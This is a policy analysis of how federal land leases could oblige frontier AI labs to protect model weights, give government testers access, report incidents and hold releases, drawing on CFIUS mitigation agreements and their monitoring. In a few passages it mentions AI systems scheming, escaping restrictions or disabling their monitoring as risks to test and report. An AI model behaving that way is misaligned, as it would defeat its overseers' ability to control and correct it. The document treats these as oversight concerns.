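RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with labs, government specialists and data center operators, published a first draft standard in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

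The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no outside connections. Computers can use the weights of protected models directly only inside the network's "weight enclaves." Each enclave stays within one building, which the owner must build to rules adapted from those for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted storage devices, not over cables. This could make it impractical to train one model across several campuses, which the draft treats as an open problem.

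The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielding, secure rooms and special chip features. These suit an infrastructure bargain especially well, because a government that leases out land before construction can require a building that the lab could later bring up to SL5, even if nobody can meet the full standard yet. The group aims for labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

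Version 0.1 has gaps as a contract standard. The company decides which of its models need protection, and its own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. A lease would have to give both decisions to someone outside the company. The draft also leaves open whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help. The company shouldn't be liable for failing to reach SL5 if SL5 depends on background checks only the government can run.

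A duty to protect weights does not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five further security levels for those ideas, but notes that someone can pass on an important insight in a short conversation. A breach of a duty to protect ideas would be almost impossible to prove, so the lease's security duty should cover only weights.

### Giving government testers access to models

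Testing access is easier to check than security because the test is whether the testers have a working login by the agreed date, and the lab controls whether they get one. None of the three state laws is known to require such access, and under SB 53 developers only have to describe how they use outside evaluators. At the federal level, CAISI tests models through voluntary agreements.

But the government can't ask to test a model it doesn't know exists. Stix and colleagues expect labs to use their most advanced systems inside the company first, partly to automate their own research, and perhaps never release some of them. SB 53 does little to reveal these systems. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use does not trigger a transparency report. The state gets a summary of any assessment the lab has made of catastrophic risk from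 internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the lab chooses.

A lease could require the lab to notify CAISI before any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in SB 53, and to open the model to testers before wide internal use. Stix and colleagues recommend testing before such use for "scheming," in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The drafter would have to define wide use, because SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively internally" without defining the phrase. The lease could set the threshold at a number of users, such as 100 employees, or at the first time the model runs research experiments without step-by-step approval.

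Testers also need a version without the safeguards that make the public model refuse dangerous requests, because those safeguards can hide what the model can do. The weights can stay on the lab's own computers. A lab could ignore the test results, so the clause should require it to answer any serious finding in writing within a fixed time, such as 14 days. This puts little burden on the lab unless it delays a release.

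### Reporting incidents by a deadline

The law already requires labs to report some incidents, so a bargain is useful here only if it covers more. The compulsory scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline is a good model. Labs would report unauthorized access, stolen data or the compromise of a critical system within 72 hours of discovery, even if no one was harmed. They would summarize less serious events, such as attempted intrusions, every quarter. A lease could also require reports when a model escapes its restrictions or disables its monitoring.

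When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as much as how long it is. The New York governor's memo, as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, counts 72 hours from the company's determination that an incident has occurred. A company could therefore investigate for two months before deciding that there was an incident and still report on time. A lease could instead start the clock when any employee responsible for security or safety has good reason to suspect an incident, and let the company correct its report later.

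The main weakness of a duty to report incidents is that a lab can hide one that no outsider notices. But incidents often come out through a victim or a former employee, and the company's emails will then show when it knew. Keeping reports confidential would encourage honest reporting, and California already exempts incident reports from its public records law.

### Following the company's own safety framework

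A bargain adds the least here, because California can already fine large developers that break their own frameworks. A federal promise to follow those frameworks would have the same vague wording. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company would check whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. A judge would have trouble deciding how much protection that requires.

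SB 53 also lets companies rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A contract could hold a company to the version in force when it signed, but a company that expected this would have good reason to make that version as loose as possible. The government would do better to pick out the few precise promises in a framework and write them into the lease as separate duties.

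### Halting at a danger threshold

A duty to halt could prevent more harm than any other duty, but it is the hardest to enforce. Outsiders can see whether a lab has released a model publicly, but they may not know whether it has stopped using one internally. A lab can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one whose weights it has released publicly.

The threshold itself has no measurable standard, as Anthropic found with its own policy. Training compute can be measured, but Belfield describes it as a stand-in that governments use because they often learn what a model can do only after training. A fixed compute threshold would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 has no such requirement, according to Fisher Phillips' *California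 Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

A time-limited hold avoids much of this difficulty. The lab would agree not to release a model until 30 days after testers got access, and CAISI could extend the hold once, by 30 days, if it made a written finding on a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon. A court could enforce the dates without judging the science, and the lab could estimate the cost before signing.

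A 60-day hold may still cost a lab too much. If a new model would add $1 billion a month to the lab's income, the hold costs about $2 billion, while federal land without power is worth about $1.3 billion to the lab if it saves two months at a 1-gigawatt site. The lab should refuse that trade, but it might accept a 30-day hold, or a 60-day hold in return for a fast grid connection.

### Disclosing investors

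An investor can learn a lab's secrets or press it to weaken security, so RAND lists vetting investors among its SL4 measures. Ownership is easy to define in percentages, and the lab controls its own share register. But it may not know who has put money into the funds that invest in it, so the duty should cover what the lab knows and what it can learn by making disclosure a condition of new investment.

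Federal securities law already makes large shareholders of listed companies identify themselves, and New York will require ownership information from private developers. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge solicitation goes further, covering the foreign connections of all participants. A lease could also require disclosure of board seats and of any investor's right to see unreleased models or technical information, which matter more than a passive 6% stake.

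### Comparing the six

| Obligation | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can the company comply alone? | Is there a standard to apply? | Does the law require it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Missing safeguards, yes; theft, often not | Yes at SL3, not at SL5 | Lists of measures; only a draft for SL5 | Only a published account of the lab's practices |
| Government testing | Yes, for models the government knows about | Yes | Dates and type of access | No general duty |
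| Incident reports | Only if the incident comes out another way | Yes | A deadline | Yes, for a narrow set of incidents |
| Own framework | Seldom | Yes | Usually too vague | Yes |
| Halting | Release, yes; internal use, often not | Yes, unless the weights are public | None for danger; dates for a hold | No |
| Investor disclosure | Partly | Mostly | Ownership and control rights | Partly |

Testing access, a list of security measures and broader incident reports should come first because they cover the largest gaps in the law and place a moderate burden on the lab. Investor disclosure is so little work that it can be included as well. A hold on releases is worth asking for when the government has something valuable to offer. An obligation that only repeats the company's own framework is not worth any leverage. Asking for everything could backfire, just as Mitch and colleagues warn that strict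 rules may keep companies out of voluntary security schemes.

### Who has to sign

A large AI campus often involves four firms. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Lancium supplied the land, Crusoe developed the data center, Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI uses them. On a federal site the government owns the land, but the developer, operator and user may still be separate companies.

Each company can keep different promises. The data center's owner controls the walls, guards and cabling, so it should promise to build for SL5 security. The cloud operator controls the servers and network and knows how many chips each customer rents, so it can report that a customer has started a very large job, though it may have no right to see what the job is. Only the AI lab can open a model to testers, report that a model has misbehaved or delay a release.

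If the government signs only with a developer such as Amentum and a lab renting from it then breaks a testing duty, the government can penalize Amentum, whose main recourse is to evict the lab, its best customer. A better lease would forbid the developer to provide computing for frontier models to any lab that has not signed its own agreement with the government. The developer can easily comply, and an inspector can check by asking who the tenants are.

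The government should attach the lab's agreement to the lease from the start, even if the developer has no tenant yet. Otherwise the developer may spend billions of dollars, find a lab that objects to testing, and ask the government to save the project by dropping the requirement. Attaching the agreement will put off some tenants, so bidders may offer less rent.

The lab's parent company should sign too, or the lab could move its training to a sister company that has made no commitments. The agreement could use SB 53's definition of an affiliate, which covers any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

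### Site, model or whole company

A duty tied to the site is the easiest to inspect. It works well for guards, cables and shielding but badly for model testing, because the lab can train its models at another site.

A duty that applies to any model trained, stored or run at the site is harder to escape. A lab that trains its newest model in Texas still has to copy the weights to the federal site to serve customers from there, which triggers the duty. The lab can avoid the duty by using the site only for older models and small experiments, but then it can't run its most profitable model on some of its most expensive equipment. How much this costs the lab depends on whether it has enough computing capacity elsewhere.

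The drafter also has to decide when a modified model is still the same model. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning toward the original model's total, which prevents a developer from splitting one large project into small pieces. A lease would also need to cover models that the lab trains elsewhere on a covered model's outputs (distillation). Proving that a lab had done this would require access to its training records.

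A company cannot avoid a duty that applies to all its operations by moving work to another campus, and states can already impose such a duty by law. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, wherever the developer trained it. A federal lease that imposed a company-wide duty would be on weaker legal ground and could cost the lab far more than the site is worth. For example, a lab that gets a fifth of its computing from a federal site will not delay every release in exchange for that site.

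Obligations that cost less to meet can cover more of the company. Labs already need staff and procedures for company-wide incident reporting under state law, so reporting to a federal agency as well adds little expense. As a landlord, the Energy Department could also justify requiring these reports, because the employees and networks behind a breach at another campus may also have access to the department's site.

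## How CFIUS agreements are negotiated and worded

Once an official knows which duties to ask for and who should sign, the agreement has to state those duties precisely enough to enforce. CFIUS agencies have written hundreds of such agreements under a statute that sets out what each one must achieve.

### From risk assessment to first draft

A buyer usually starts by filing a notice, a full written description of the deal. CFIUS then has 45 days to review it. If CFIUS needs longer, it can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances.

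CFIUS has to analyze the risk before it can demand anything. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023), divides the risk into threat, vulnerabilities and consequences. If a foreign company wanted to buy an American firm that stores hospitals' medical records, the threat would be that the buyer's government could order the buyer to hand over the records. The vulnerability would be that the buyer's engineers could log in to the American servers from abroad. The consequence would be that a foreign spy agency could learn which American officials have illnesses they want to hide.

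The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to analyze the threat. Any agency that sees an unresolved concern must recommend a response and contribute to the analysis, and agencies that favor a different response must justify it in writing. The government therefore has a written account of the danger before anyone drafts a term to remove it. The Energy Department would need a similar record to defend a clause about AI models in court.

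CFIUS may accept an agreement only if it decides the terms resolve the national security concern. It must consider whether the terms are likely to be effective, whether someone can verify compliance, and whether the government can monitor and enforce them. According to its website, CFIUS may also use an agreement only when no other law gives the government adequate authority to deal with the risk.

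A lab's duty to give testers a login by a set date would meet this standard, but a promise to act "as appropriate" would not.

The Treasury Secretary picks a lead agency to negotiate for the committee. The government often writes the first draft, and the two sides then tend to exchange several more. Some companies and their advisers complain that the government can misunderstand how the business works when it writes the first draft. Officials who have never run a large AI cluster would probably make the same mistake with an AI lab.

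### The three-day deadline

Before December 2024, the regulations set no deadline for answering the government's draft. Treasury proposed in April 2024 that companies should ordinarily have three business days. Several commenters objected that a company could not consult its engineers, work out the operational effects and agree on a reply so quickly. One warned that companies might accept terms without analyzing them.

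The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that November, drops the automatic deadline. Instead, the staff chairperson, who manages CFIUS's cases, may set a deadline of at least three business days, taking into account factors such as the time left in the investigation, the security risk and how promptly the company has answered so far. The company can ask for an extension in writing. If it misses the deadline, CFIUS may reject its notice, and the company then has to file again.

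Treasury said some companies had been slow to answer, which made it hard to finish investigations on time. Commenters said that a buyer that has already closed its deal has less reason to hurry, and that rejecting its notice would end the review while the danger remained. Treasury replied that rejection was optional and that CFIUS could impose conditions on its own authority in the meantime. Treasury refused to set a deadline for the government's drafts because nine agencies have to contribute to them.

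Companies get more time by withdrawing their notices and filing again. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, 58 of them after the investigation had begun, and refiled 51. CFIUS reports that most of the companies that withdrew wanted more time to consider its terms.

An Energy Department lease has no statutory deadline, and at Savannah River the department took more than seven months just to choose a developer. The department could save time by publishing its draft security and testing agreement with the request for bids. Labs could then point out technical mistakes and estimate what the terms would cost before they bid. The law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) similarly advises buyers to work out before negotiations begin whether the deal would still make sense under the terms CFIUS is likely to want.

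### Signing, amending and ending an agreement

Seven agencies signed mitigation agreements for the government in 2025. An agreement binds whoever later takes over the company's position. It lasts until it ends under its terms or CFIUS terminates it "in its sole discretion," so the company cannot cancel it alone the way Anthropic could cancel its pause commitment.

The lead agency can negotiate changes to an agreement, but it must report any material change to the rest of the committee, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and any other agency with an interest in the change. The Treasury Secretary and the lead agency must also review old agreements periodically, and amend or end any that the threat no longer justifies.

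CFIUS ends agreements much more often than it rewrites them. It terminated 23 agreements and sets of conditions in 2025 and materially modified four. In 2024 it terminated 25 and modified four, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The number in force fell from 242 to 234 during 2025.

At that rate, CFIUS materially changes fewer than one agreement in fifty each year. That pace may suit a factory or a port, but the tests and security tools an AI lab uses can be out of date within months. An AI agreement would need a quicker way to update technical details without reopening the whole contract.

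One commenter on the 2024 rule asked CFIUS to keep a standard record of how each agreement should be interpreted after signing, because the people who enforce it may not be the people who negotiated it. Treasury did not adopt the idea. CFIUS does meet with the other side at the start of some agreements to settle questions of interpretation, and minutes signed by both sides would provide much of what the commenter wanted.

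### The usual terms

CFIUS keeps individual agreements confidential, but its annual report lists the kinds of terms it used in 2025. The table shows the main terms, the danger each addresses in a foreign purchase, and a version of each adapted to an AI lab.

| Usual term | Danger in a foreign purchase | Version for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| A security officer, director or board observer whom the government approves | The owner overrules the staff who protect secrets | An officer who can report to the government without asking the chief executive |
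| A corporate security committee | Directors loyal to the owner decide sensitive matters | A committee that receives test results and incident reports |
| Access only for authorized people | The owner's staff copy technology or data | A short list of people who can reach model weights |
| Separate networks, with certain equipment and operations only in the United States | The owner reaches systems from abroad | Weights only on named machines at the site |
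| Approved suppliers | A supplier plants a back door | Approval of the firms that supply or repair servers |
| Approval before the owner increases its stake or rights | The owner gains control in small steps | Approval before a new investor can see unreleased models |
| Compliance policies, training and reports | Staff don't know the rules, or managers hide a breach | The same |

In the medical records example, CFIUS could require the company to block logins from abroad, keep the records in the United States and make an approved officer responsible for both measures. Each term would address a danger identified in the risk analysis.

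The wording also determines whether a company can proceed when the government is slow to respond. Some agreements require the government's "non-objection" before a company moves data to a new location, and its approval before the foreign owner increases its stake. If a clause counts silence as consent after a fixed number of days, the company can go ahead once that period passes without an answer. If it requires approval, the company has to wait. A lab would want non-objection for routine software changes, and the government should insist on approval for anything hard to undo, such as moving model weights overseas.

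Companies must report actual and suspected violations, answer the government's questions and often file annual reports. The statute requires the chief executive or a designee to certify that, to the best of their knowledge, certain information about carrying out an agreement is accurate and complete. Federal law on false statements applies, so an executive has a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

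The government also has to write a plan for each agreement. The plan names the lead agency and says how and how often that agency will check compliance, whether an outside firm will help, and what the government will do if the company does not cooperate. CFIUS reports that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has such a plan. A lease for an AI data center should have one before the lab moves in, because otherwise the lab may be the only party that has thought about how the agreement will work.

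### What came from defense contracting

Several of these terms resemble an older arrangement for defense contractors. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work for the US government, and it can lose that clearance because of foreign ownership. StoneTurn's *Mitigating National Security Threats in Commercial Transactions* names CFIUS and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most cleared contractors, as the two government bodies that handle such risks in business.

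A foreign owner can keep the contractor's clearance by giving up some control. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to American citizens whom the government has approved. Under a voting trust, it transfers legal title to its shares to government-approved American trustees. A less restrictive special security agreement lets the owner keep a seat on the board, but independent directors and a government security committee of cleared directors and managers oversee the classified work. The contractor also controls visits from its parent company and monitors electronic communications with it.

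CFIUS's list of mitigation measures for 2025 includes proxy agreements, voting trusts, security committees, government-approved directors, advance approval of visits by foreign nationals and limits on communication with the foreign investor. CFIUS uses these measures for companies that may do no classified work.

Proxies and voting trusts would make little sense for a lab with American owners, since the government cares about how the lab behaves, not who votes its shares. The committee and the approved officer are more useful. A director normally owes loyalty to the shareholders, so the agreement would have to state that the approved director may report a breach to the government even when the board objects.

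A lab's situation is also more like the contractor's than a foreign buyer's. The contractor accepts supervision to get classified contracts, just as a lab would accept it to get power or land. But the government can stop a contractor's work years later by withdrawing its clearance, and it would find it much harder to withdraw a power line.

### How many deals end with an agreement

Most deals that CFIUS reviews go through without an agreement, and the share that needs one has roughly halved since 2023.

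| Year | Notices | Cleared with a mitigation agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 41 | 14% |
| 2023 | 233 | 35 | 15% |
| 2024 | 209 | 16 | 8% |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 | 7% |

Dechert gives 239 notices for 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report* (2024) and Davis Polk's *Treasury Department releases 2023 CFIUS annual report* (2024) both give 233. The shares are also somewhat too low, because a company that withdraws and refiles counts twice among the notices. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS Annual Report For 2023 Highlights Increasing Focus on Compliance and Enforcement* puts the 2023 share at about 21% of distinct deals.

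CFIUS also publishes a higher figure for all mitigation measures and conditions, which was 43 in 2023 and 25 in both 2024 and 2025. The extra cases are mostly deals that CFIUS did not clear. In 2025, they included seven deals that the parties abandoned. CFIUS signed agreements to address remaining risks in two of those, and Treasury set conditions in the letters that allowed the other five to withdraw. In three more cases, CFIUS used temporary protections while it studied the deal. The nine extra cases in 2024 were seven abandoned deals, one deal under temporary protections and one in which the president ordered the sale of land near an Air Force base in Wyoming.

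The smaller figure is the better guide for an AI program, since it counts the deals that went ahead under lasting duties. A program for frontier labs and their landlords would involve perhaps a few dozen agreements, fewer than CFIUS added in 2022 alone. The number of agreements therefore shouldn't be a serious obstacle, though each one would require more technical knowledge than most CFIUS agreements.

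### The objection to open-ended agreements

On 21 February 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, which promises faster approval for investors from allied countries. In section 2(g), the administration says it will stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversaries such as China. In general, it wants agreements to consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set time, rather than expensive duties that never end.

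Nobody has established why mitigation agreements became rarer in 2024, but the policy cannot be the cause, because CFIUS made that year's decisions under President Biden. Another law firm, Debevoise, warned in its *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025) that any effect of the policy might not show until the figures for 2025 or later. The 2025 figures are slightly lower again, but Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the lower mitigation numbers partly to lapses in government funding, which paused the deadlines for CFIUS cases.

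The administration has a point about cost. A company under a perpetual agreement keeps paying for officers, audits and reports even if the original danger has gone, and old agreements take up agency time that could go to new cases. CFIUS has a legal duty to end outdated agreements, but officials have reason to let them run because they may be blamed for what follows if they end one too early.

Some risks end once the buyer completes a task, such as selling a sensitive division. Others last as long as the buyer owns the company, so a finite list of tasks would not address them. The administration itself accepted a lasting arrangement when it let Nippon Steel, from allied Japan, buy U.S. Steel. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the government received a perpetual "golden share," which means specified decisions require its consent.

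For AI, how long a duty should last depends on the duty. A lab can finish building a shielded room by a fixed date, and a 30-day hold on a release ends by itself. But the lab has to protect model weights for as long as they are worth stealing. An official who wanted to respect the policy could make that duty end when the lab removes its last important model from the site. That is a definite event, though neither side can know the date in advance.

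### TikTok and the limits of wording

In the TikTok case, the government negotiated in detail over a mitigation agreement and then decided the proposed terms would not work. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok without asking CFIUS for clearance. CFIUS later reviewed the deal, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American TikTok business. The government did not enforce the order and negotiated with ByteDance instead.

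TikTok's August 2022 draft was about 90 pages long and contained most of the usual terms. A separate American subsidiary would control American users' data, under directors the government had approved. Oracle would store the data and inspect the app's source code. The government could have the app shut down in the United States if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok reported spending more than $2 billion on carrying out the plan before anyone had signed it.

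In 2023, officials told ByteDance it would have to sell TikTok's U.S. business. In the court case that followed, the government argued that some data would still reach China under the proposed agreement and that it lacked the means to check whether ByteDance was complying with the rest of the terms. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the source code, which ran to about two billion lines and which ByteDance would keep changing in the meantime. The government would have had to trust ByteDance, which must obey Chinese law, to report its own breaches.

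Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). ByteDance eventually agreed to cut its share of the American business to below 20%.

The TikTok agreement depended on inspecting something too large and changeable to inspect, and the government did not trust the company to be honest about what inspectors would miss. A longer agreement would not have solved either problem.

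An American lab does not answer to a rival government, so officials have less reason to assume bad faith, but they would have the same trouble inspecting a frontier model. Nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads code, and testers can see only how the model behaves in the situations they try. A clause requiring a lab to guarantee that its model has no hidden goals would therefore fail the statute's verifiability test, while one about who can log in or when testers get access would pass.

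It was also easier for the government to reject TikTok's terms because it could force a sale, a remedy the Energy Department would not have against a lab.

### Rewriting a vague promise as a clause

In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights." A company could keep that promise by hiring one more security guard. The following clause, written for a lab that uses an Energy Department site, turns part of the promise into a duty that an inspector could check. It builds on RAND's SL3 measure that lets people access weights only through restricted software.

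> 1. "Covered Weights" means the unpublished weights of any model that the Company trains, stores or runs at the Site and whose training uses more than 10²⁶ calculations.
> 2. From 1 July 2027, the Company shall let people read or copy Covered Weights only through the software listed in Annex A, and shall let only people on the Access List use that software. The list may not exceed 50 people without the Department's written consent.
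> 3. The Security Officer shall keep the Access List and shall, within one business day, remove anyone who no longer needs access. The Company shall appoint a Security Officer only with the Department's prior approval. If the post falls vacant, the Company shall propose a replacement within ten business days.
> 4. The Company shall record who used the software, when, from which machine and how much data they copied. It shall keep each record for three years in a form that people on the Access List cannot alter, and shall give the Department any record within five business days of a request.
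> 5. The Security Officer shall report any suspected breach of paragraph 2 to the Department within 72 hours after any security employee first has good reason to suspect it.
> 6. The Company may propose a change to Annex A by sending the Department a description and test results. The change takes effect after 15 business days unless the Department objects. If waiting would leave Covered Weights exposed, the Company may make the change at once and tell the Department within one business day. Any other change to this clause requires both parties' signatures.
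> 7. The Department shall review this clause every year. The clause ends when the Company has removed all Covered Weights from the Site, or earlier if the Department finds that the threat no longer requires it. It binds any successor to the Company.

The numbers are examples for the two sides to negotiate. The clause requires a result, whereas the original promise was about spending. An inspector can test paragraph 2 by trying to copy a file from an account that is not on the list. The Security Officer is personally accountable for the list, and the Department can use the records to discover a breach that the officer missed or hid.

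Paragraph 6 separates the duty from the software, which the lab will replace often. The lab can install a better tool in three weeks without renegotiating the lease, but a new executive cannot drop the 50-person limit for convenience. Because the Department's silence counts as consent, weaker software could become the agreed standard if nobody there reads the proposal. The Department therefore needs at least one qualified person to review such proposals. The lease would set the consequences of a breach separately.

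The clause would do well on verification and monitoring, but its effectiveness depends on the attacker. It should make theft harder for criminals and most employees, but not for a dishonest person on the list. Leading state hackers might break the software itself. If the Department named those hackers as the threat in its risk analysis, CFIUS's standard would require more, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building.

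## Monitoring compliance

A 50-person limit on access to model weights matters only if someone checks who accessed the weights against the approved list. CFIUS agencies have supervised terms of this kind since about 2000, when roughly five agreements were in force. The agencies rely heavily on people the company employs or pays.

### How CFIUS supervises an agreement

Once the parties sign an agreement, Treasury chooses one or more agencies to monitor it. Treasury has helped monitor every new agreement since 2019, usually with a more specialized department in the lead. Treasury, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice monitor most agreements, according to *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

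GAO reviewed 19 agreements, a sample that shows how supervision works but is too small to represent the rest. Seventeen required the company to appoint people who met set criteria. One gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a US resident, hold only US citizenship and be eligible for a Secret clearance. The monitoring agencies interview nominees and can reject them. The officer then manages day-to-day compliance and reports violations. Some companies also have a security director, who sits on the board and checks that its decisions comply with the agreement.

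Eight of the 19 agreements made the company hire an outside firm. An auditor judges whether the company complied over a past period. A third-party monitor works alongside the company all the time and reports to the government. Under one agreement, a company had to replace certain software while a monitor reviewed the work on site.

Sixteen agreements let the government enter the company's buildings, read its records and question its staff. Officials agree on an agenda with the company before a visit, then inspect systems, interview managers and ordinary employees, and follow up on old problems. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists. Afterward they can tell the company to fix the problems they found, and in one case they had it rewrite a policy and its staff training. Agreeing on the agenda in advance saves time, but it also lets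 a careless company clean up problems before officials arrive.

Between visits, the agencies rely on the company's periodic reports and on tips from the public. Companies themselves report most of the violations the agencies learn about, according to Colin Costello, a lawyer and former CFIUS official quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2026). In May 2023, the official who ran CFIUS said it was starting to receive voluntary disclosures "for the first time," according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Head Says Gov't Is Mitigating More Deals, Still Debating Outbound Screening* (2023).

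### Site visits and staff

CFIUS agencies made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025. MLex calculates that the five-year average was 47, or 39 without 2024, and attributes the unusually high 2024 figure to a push for compliance under President Biden.

With roughly 240 agreements in force, the average agreement would get a visit about every three years at the 2024 rate and about every six at the 2025 rate. Treasury officials told GAO that a simple agreement may need no visits while a complex one may need several a year, so the average is a slightly unfair measure of the agencies' monitoring. An agreement that protects data or technology, as a lab's would, is usually complex.

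The Biden administration had also expanded Treasury's CFIUS program from 88 full-time positions in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, and it asked for 138 in fiscal 2025. Those staff review new deals as well as monitor old ones. Visits halved in the year after this expansion, so a larger staff does not guarantee more inspections if the next administration has other priorities.

### What GAO found about capacity

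GAO did its audit between September 2022 and January 2024, after the number of agreements had nearly quadrupled in ten years. The Defense Department wanted each officer to handle about 15 agreements, but each had about 27, and the department could not make the one or two visits a year it planned for each case. Treasury thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements it managed about one every three years.

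The Energy Department, whose leases are the best legal means of imposing AI conditions, was also short of staff. One office handled all its CFIUS work, and officials said they sometimes declined to lead on agreements in their own field because they lacked the resources. They relied on the national laboratories and the NNSA for technical help. An AI program could use the same experts, but the department would need new staff to manage it.

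Officials told GAO that the first months of an agreement take the most work. The company nominates its officers, writes policies and hires outside firms, and the agency often loses the chance to object after a fixed period. Violations are also most common in these months. A similarly overloaded Energy Department officer could miss the 15-day window in the sample access clause.

Treasury was planning to roughly double its monitoring staff, but had estimated the number without analyzing its staffing needs. GAO recommended that Treasury do that analysis and that the CFIUS agencies regularly discuss staffing with one another. Treasury agreed. In August 2025, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) asked GAO in a letter to examine again whether staff and resources were adequate for monitoring.

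### When the company pays its monitor

The company being monitored, not the government, hires and pays CFIUS monitors and auditors, though the agencies can reject a firm and comment on its work plan. This saves public money, but it gives a firm that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient with the company.

CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists terms meant to prevent conflicts of interest involving monitors, auditors and security officers, or to ensure that the agencies learn of them. Disclosure helps less than prevention, because a firm that earns $2 million a year as a monitor and hopes to win a $20 million consulting contract from the same company has a motive to overlook problems, even if everyone knows about the conflict. Treasury officials told GAO they wanted more staff partly to rely less on outside monitors.

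An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to arrange audits. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

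A lease could copy most of this. The lab would pay an annual fee into an escrow account, the Energy Department would choose the monitor, and a different firm would recheck a sample of its work. Few firms understand frontier models, so a random choice might have only three candidates.

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company can still depend on it. METR has received access and free tokens (units of model use) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it needs their cooperation to do its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and Anthropic also wants them to be financially and operationally independent. But an evaluator still depends on a lab in an important way if the lab can decline to invite it back. A contract could fix this by giving evaluators a right to access that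 the lab cannot withdraw.

### What shows at the data center and what does not

| Fact | Where an outsider can check it | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | Meters at the utility or on-site plant | What the computers are working on |
| Hardware | A count in the building, compared with purchase records | Chips the lab uses at other sites |
| Physical security | Doors, guards, cables and shielding | What happens between visits |
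| Access logs | Door and server records at the site | Copies of the weights kept elsewhere |
| Size of computing jobs | The cloud operator's records | Whether a job was training or something else |
| Test results | Only the lab's files and staff | Tests the lab ran and did not record |
| Internal deployment | Only the lab's usage records | Uses the lab did not log |
| Training decisions | Only the lab's plans, messages and staff | Reasons nobody wrote down |

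An inspector at the site can check most security duties. Safety duties depend mainly on the last three rows.

Power readings are of limited use for monitoring compliance. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site holds 700,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and each does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Together they would pass 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, in about four days. A lab could start and finish such a run between monthly inspections, and the power readings would show only that the data center was busy.

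Records of chip use are better. The operator could report the total hours that chips ran, the lab could list its large jobs, and a monitor could compare the two. In the example, a 10²⁶-operation run would use about 70 million chip-hours, less than 5% of the roughly 1.5 billion the site would supply in a quarter. The lab's list would therefore have to account for nearly all the site's chip-hours to rule out an undeclared run of that size. Even then, a lab could describe a training run as a batch of small experiments, and only someone who could read the code or question the engineers would know.

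### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence of what an outsider can learn with that kind of access. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

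According to passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also showed METR scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, none of which are visible at a data center.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

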